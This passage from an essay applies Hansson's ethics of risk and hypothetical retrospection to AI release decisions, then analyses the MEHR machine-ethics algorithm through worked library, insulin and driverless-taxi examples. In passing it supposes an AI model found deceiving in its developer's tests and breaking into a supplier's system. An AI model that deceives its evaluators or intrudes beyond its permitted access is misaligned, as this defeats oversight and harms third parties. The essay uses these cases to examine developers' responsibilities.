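Another difficulty arises from Hansson's view that uncertainty tends to widen the range of permissible choices. He calls this effect *uncertainty transduction*, because uncertainty about facts turns into moral freedom. In one of his examples, a man is buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday. If he knows which of two plays she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it, but if he has very little idea, he may feel free to choose the one he would rather see.

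Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause a disaster. A company could therefore claim the husband's freedom and release its model, and a government could claim the same freedom and ban it. If both are right, the principle protects against neither haste nor excessive delay.

The examples support a weaker conclusion. If the cure rates for two drugs are unreliable, the doctor no longer has to prescribe the one with the higher figure, but she still may not prescribe an untested drug. The uncertainty weakens only the argument that relied on the estimates, and her other obligations remain. Similarly, a company that shows its critics' estimates of disaster are unreliable has answered the argument based on those estimates, but it still has to answer for the deception it found in its own tests. If the benefits of its model are also uncertain, the argument for releasing it is weaker too.

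Hansson also mentions clinical trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random. On an influential view, this is permissible because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. An AI company might say that it is also running an experiment whose result nobody knows. But patients in a trial normally agree to take part, whereas the supplier whose system the model broke into had not agreed to anything. Researchers can also stop a trial if one treatment turns out to be dangerous.

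### What developers owe the people they put at risk

The strongest check on this freedom in Hansson's article is everyone's *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by other people. He bases it on the more familiar principle that I may not impose even a minor loss on you against your will to get a larger gain for myself or a third person. Once the principle covers risks as well as losses, we must often make exceptions to it, and we have to decide when they are justified.

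Risk analysts usually call a risk acceptable if it is too small to worry about or if the benefits to society outweigh it. An AI developer could make either argument. Hansson finds both inadequate because they detach the risk from the people who bear it.

Hansson also considers a test from negligence law, which is whether an average person would take a precaution if they bore all its costs and received all its benefits. He accepts this as a warning sign but thinks it too lax, because some people are more cautious than average and others should not override their caution without good reason. His point matters for AI because developers share some of the largest risks. An engineer may sincerely think a small chance of extinction is worth taking for new medicines, even though her own children would die too, but that doesn't entitle her to take the chance on behalf of neighbours who disagree.

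Hansson's own solution is the mutual exchange of risks and benefits, as when drivers accept the danger from one another's cars. The risks can be of different kinds. Someone who never travels by car may have to accept the risks of traffic in exchange for using a wood stove that pollutes the air more than other people's stoves. Similarly, a farmer who never uses AI might have to accept some risk from it if he benefits from it in another way, such as through a medicine it helped to discover. But if he gets no benefit from AI, and his local hospital closes for a week after someone uses an AI model to carry out a cyberattack on it, he has a strong complaint against the company that released the model carelessly.

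The developer's choice of alternatives for comparison also matters. Hansson says that they must be socially realistic. A driver can't compare today's traffic with a world in which only he may drive, so he has to accept the benefits and risks of driving together. Most of the benefits of AI don't depend on releasing a model before it passes its tests. If a later release would bring the farmer nearly the same benefits with much less risk, the developer can't use those benefits to justify the extra risk. A developer can't meet this demanding standard by showing that the farmer is better off than he would be in a world without AI.

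An earlier version of the criterion, which van de Poel quotes, requires the risk to be part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". The 2007 article leaves out "equitable" but refers readers to the earlier paper. The word matters if the farmer gains a little while the company's owners gain billions by exposing him to the risk.

It is less clear how anyone could show that a risk of extinction works to the farmer's advantage. People have had a century to see what they gain from cars and how many of them die, but there is no such record for extinction. If the developer weighs the farmer's possible gains and losses by guessed probabilities, it is calculating expected utility again, only for one person at a time. Hansson's article does not describe another way to make the comparison.

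Several of the rival criteria van de Poel lists would be stricter here. According to one, imposing a risk is acceptable only to the extent that people can reverse, repair or compensate for the harm, which nobody could do after extinction. Another forbids anyone to hold arbitrary power over the safe options of the people at risk, so a company that decided alone could fail it even if everyone benefited. A third requires informed and voluntary consent, which is common in medicine but would be very hard to get from everyone an AI model might affect.

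Hansson's criterion requires none of these things. A developer could meet it without asking the farmer, as long as the arrangement benefited him. Yet Hansson rejected the negligence test because it could override the wishes of unusually cautious people, and his own criterion seems open to the same objection. A cautious farmer may decide that, for him, the medicines are not worth the risks. A convergence seminar before the release would at least let people like him say so, although the company could still ignore their advice.

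## Programming the method into machines

A company can take months to decide whether to release a model and can ask the public for advice, but a machine already in use may have to choose within a second, with nobody to consult. Its programmers therefore have to build in any moral reasoning beforehand. Researchers in machine ethics try to do this. *Computational Machine Ethics*, by Zhong, Song and colleagues, describes the field as bringing moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making.

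Some researchers train a system on examples of human judgments, while others write moral principles into it as rules. Kolker and colleagues at the University of Manchester took the second approach. They chose Hansson's method because earlier rule-based systems had mostly ignored uncertainty or maximized expected utility, and because the method doesn't commit a machine to one moral theory. They later named their algorithm Machine Ethics Hypothetical Retrospection, or MEHR.

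### How the algorithm compares actions

A programmer gives the algorithm a list of actions, the branches that could follow each one, the probabilities, and one or more moral principles. For every branch, the algorithm generates an argument that it was acceptable to choose the action that led there. It then compares this argument with those for the other actions. An argument for another action defeats it if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

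- Did this branch violate a principle that the other branch did not?
- Was a violation of that principle more likely under this action than under the other?

The question about likelihood keeps the algorithm from classifying an action as wrong because of bad luck. It stands in for Hansson's condition that people must judge a decision by what they knew when they made it. For utilitarianism, the theory that people should do as much good as possible, the questions are whether the other branch had higher utility and whether the other action had higher expected utility.

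The algorithm adds up the probabilities of each action's undefeated branches to get the action's *acceptability*, then chooses the action with the highest acceptability. An acceptability of 1 means that no branch of the action leads to negative retrospection.

In the choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii, the winning branch of the toss defeats the apple's only branch, so the apple has an acceptability of 0. The toss had better prospects than the apple, so the apple doesn't defeat the losing branch, and the toss has an acceptability of 1.

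Kolker and colleagues put a holiday in a higher *utility class* than apples, which makes it immeasurably better than any number of them. The programmer therefore doesn't have to force everything onto one scale or decide how many apples a holiday is worth. But they admit the awkward result that a minute chance of the holiday would outweigh a free apple every day for life.

The algorithm also accepts probabilities in words, using a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. "Probable", for example, means 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. This partly meets Hansson's aim of doing without exact probabilities, although someone still has to decide that an event is probable.

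### The library and the borrowed book

Kolker and colleagues tested the algorithm on an automated university library. A student logs in the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would help the student but would use the other students' data without their consent.

If the system recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The student's chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so recommending it gives a pass probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the system ignores the book, the probability is 0.3. If the system recommends it, there is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

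The table shows the choices when a pass is worth 1 and discovery has different costs.

| Cost of discovery | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.3 | Ignore |

When the cost of discovery is zero, the only branch that gives grounds for complaint is the one in which the system ignores the book and the student fails. That branch has a probability of 0.7, so ignoring the book has an acceptability of 0.3 and recommending it has an acceptability of 1. A student who fails after a recommendation has no such complaint, because the system gave them the better chance. The choice changes to ignoring the book when the cost of discovery passes 4.8, which is also the point where the two options have equal expected value.

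Kolker and colleagues then added a rule against misusing data, such as a data protection law might impose. Every branch of recommending breaks the rule and no branch of ignoring does, so recommending has an acceptability of 0. Ignoring still has only 0.3, because a student who fails can still complain that the book would probably have helped. The algorithm ignores the book, although this is a moral dilemma in Hansson's sense. (The paper's pseudocode would give ignoring an acceptability of 1 here, because it cancels defeats that point in opposite directions, but the choice is the same.)

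The algorithm can provide a better explanation for this choice than a bare score could. A student who asks why the system didn't mention the book can be told that recommending it was certain to misuse other people's data.

### The lost insulin

The library makes one choice, but most machines have to plan several steps ahead. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends MEHR to plans that specify what to do in each situation at each time. The algorithm first discards any plan that another plan matches or beats on every consideration. It then compares the possible courses of events under the remaining plans, as the earlier version compares branches.

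It chooses the plan with the lowest *non-acceptability*, which is the probability of negative retrospection, added up over the moral theories in use. For a plan $\pi$ with possible histories $h$:

$$N(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h)\,k(h)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability of a history and $k(h)$ is the number of moral theories under which some other plan defeats it. The programmer can also rank the theories. An objection to a plan under a lower-ranked theory then fails if a higher-ranked theory favours that plan over the alternative behind the objection.

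The test case is a dilemma from the philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it.

In a simple two-hour version, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his probability of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin at once, he and Carla each have a 0.25 chance of dying. The programmer ranks an absolute ban on stealing equally with a utilitarian theory that counts both lives. Waiting then has a non-acceptability of 0.84, the probability that Hal dies. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1, because every history in which he steals breaks the ban. Under MEHR, Hal should therefore wait, although this makes him more than three times as likely to die as stealing would.

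The full experiment covers 200 minutes in ten-minute steps. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin, and a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. After a theft, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step. Hal can also leave one of two sums of money, the larger of which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin. Here the algorithm uses separate theories for Hal's life and Carla's life.

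| Moral theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Both lives, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's life first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both lives and a ban that compensation lifts | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

By Kolker and colleagues' definitions, the 0.109 must come from the histories in which Carla dies. They suggest that it probably reflects the outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but the same plan has a non-acceptability of 0 when Hal's life ranks first. This means that no other plan offers him better prospects, so no objection on his behalf can defeat this one.

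The other scores support this. To steal the insulin, Hal has to avoid arrest and survive two steps without it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. Adding 0.128 to 0.109 gives the 0.237 in the table. With compensation, the theft remains wrong only in the 30% of cases where the money falls short, and 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 gives 0.147. (The paper lists that last run as ranking Hal's life above Carla's, but the score fits equal ranks.)

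These figures make the theft look worse than it does in the paper, where the authors say it matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. If Hal gets the insulin, Carla has about an 85% chance of dying in the remaining three hours, so he is close to exchanging her life for his.

They also explain why the ban on stealing prevents the theft in the simple version but not in the full one. Hal sets out to steal in both, but in the full version he will probably die or be arrested first. The algorithm counts only completed thefts, so the ban adds just 0.128 to the score. Hansson's method is for judging the decision, and it is hard to see why a decision to steal becomes so much more acceptable because the thief is likely to die on the way.

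### Goals, budgets and computing costs

The 2025 version also accounts for machines that have ordinary jobs. Kolker and colleagues imagine a system that manages a company's investments and gives to charity until the company is bankrupt. To prevent this, the programmer sets a budget, and the algorithm rejects any plan whose expected cost exceeds it. The algorithm then finds the remaining plans with the lowest non-acceptability and chooses the cheapest of them.

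The insulin problem is small, with 286 combinations of a situation and a time, and a laptop solved each variant in about a twentieth of a second. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and MEHR has to compare each plan's histories with those of the others. The authors expect running time and memory to grow exponentially too, and recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They suggest looking only a few steps ahead or taking a random sample of histories. Sampling could easily miss a rare disaster, which is often the branch that Hansson most wants people to consider.

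Much of this difficulty would affect any system that judges actions by their consequences. *Accounting for Context* (2026), drawing on work by Stenseke, gives three reasons: the number of possible actions grows rapidly, uncertainty makes prediction computationally demanding, and so does the involvement of other agents. The paper concludes that some moral theories suit a machine with limited computing power better than others. Checking whether an action violates a ban on stealing takes much less computation than predicting everything that might follow from a theft.

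### Back to expected utility

Kolker and colleagues present MEHR as an alternative to maximizing expected utility. The 2025 definitions imply, however, that the two methods lead to the same choices when the only moral theory is utilitarian.

Let $u(b)$ be the utility of branch $b$ and $EU(a)$ the expected utility of action $a$. A branch $b'$ of action $a'$ defeats a branch $b$ of action $a$ only if

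$$u(b') > u(b) \quad \text{and} \quad EU(a') > EU(a)$$

If $a$ has the highest expected utility, no other action meets the condition on the right. Nothing can defeat any branch of $a$, so its non-acceptability is 0.

If $a$ does not have the highest expected utility, some action $a'$ has a higher one. An average is never above the best outcome or below the worst, so

$$\max u(b') \ge EU(a') > EU(a) \ge \min u(b)$$

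The best branch of $a'$ therefore defeats the worst branch of $a$, and the non-acceptability of $a$ is above 0. Since MEHR selects whatever has the lowest non-acceptability, it selects exactly the actions with the highest expected utility. The same proof works for plans.

(The 2023 version differs when there are ties, because actions with equal expected utility can defeat each other. Given a certain gain of 1 or an even chance of 2 or nothing, it gives the certain gain an acceptability of 0 and the gamble 0.5.)

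A machine that ran MEHR with a single theory that counted deaths would send Hansson's repairman into the leaking factory. The arguments from each branch would affect how the machine explained its decision, but not what it decided. MEHR can depart from expected utility only when the programmer adds another theory or uses one that isn't utilitarian. MEHR is still useful, since many people hold several moral principles, but how it combines them then matters a great deal.

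### A probable small wrong against an improbable death

MEHR takes into account how likely an action is to violate a principle, but not how serious the violation would be. Suppose a taxi firm has promised a passenger that its driverless car will get her to the station before her train leaves. If the car speeds past a school, it will arrive on time but has a 1% chance of killing a child. If it keeps to the speed limit, nobody will die, but it has a 50% chance of arriving late.

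The firm has programmed in two principles of equal rank, one against killing people and one against breaking promises. Speeding leads to negative retrospection only if a child dies, so its acceptability is 0.99. Driving normally leads to negative retrospection whenever the passenger misses her train, so its acceptability is 0.5, and MEHR therefore selects speeding.

Hansson's rule for dilemmas can instead favor driving normally over speeding. It scores how badly each action violates moral requirements from each viewpoint, then selects the action whose worst score is lowest. Someone might give speeding a score of 8 if a child dies, even after allowing for the low probability, and driving normally a score of 2 if the passenger is late. If these are the worst scores for each action, the rule selects driving normally.

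The firm could rank the principle against killing above the one about promises. MEHR would then drive normally, but it would also break any promise if keeping it added a one-in-a-billion risk of a death. Or the firm could put both wrongs on one scale and count a death as, say, a thousand broken promises. That would give a sensible answer here, but the machine would be maximizing expected utility again.

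The 2025 framework allows a moral theory to balance several considerations in its own way, so a programmer could build in a measure of gravity. Kolker and colleagues haven't tried this, and the programmer, like Hansson's factory owner, would have to work out where the scores come from.

Another problem with adding up theories is that the result can depend on whether the programmer writes one broad principle or several narrow ones. A programmer who bans trespassing as well as stealing gives Hal two violations for the same act. In the two-hour version, this would raise the non-acceptability of stealing from 1 to 2.

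### What the programmer has to supply

The 2023 version of MEHR leaves out Hansson's search for the branches that are hardest to defend, because the programmer supplies the branches. The 2025 version generates histories itself, but only from the situations, actions and probabilities in the programmer's model. Hal's options in the full experiment include stealing the insulin and leaving money for it, but not asking Carla for some or calling an ambulance, so retrospection within the model cannot show that he should have asked her.

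A language model might help with some of this work. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which a person enters a planning problem and broad principles, such as privacy, and a language model drafts specific rules. The person corrects the rules and rates their importance from 1 to 5, and an ordinary planning program uses them to produce a plan. In an earlier evaluation, the underlying method generated usable code 82.2% of the time with an open-weight model that is now well behind the best. The prototype doesn't use hypothetical retrospection, and its users still supply the possible actions. But a similar tool could ask a language model to suggest missing actions and branches, which is closer to the search Hansson had in mind.

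MEHR also applies retrospection only from the end of each branch, whereas Hansson allows it from any moment in the branch. The 2023 paper describes a case in which an action makes someone unhappy but the person is compensated before the branch ends, and it leaves open how to treat the temporary unhappiness. The 2025 version can count such a harm because it adds up utility over the course of the branch, but it still evaluates each plan only from the final moment.

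Kolker and colleagues say that reasoning of this kind "resonates with humans", and they expect this to make machines easier to understand and trust. Their hope is reasonable, since the exchange of objection and reply resembles an ordinary argument about a decision that went wrong. But neither paper tests it with people, and nobody seems to have done so since, as the 2025 paper appears to be the latest published work on MEHR. Researchers could give one group MEHR's explanation of the library's choice and another group a calculation of expected utility, then ask both groups whether the choice was right and what the system would do in a new case.
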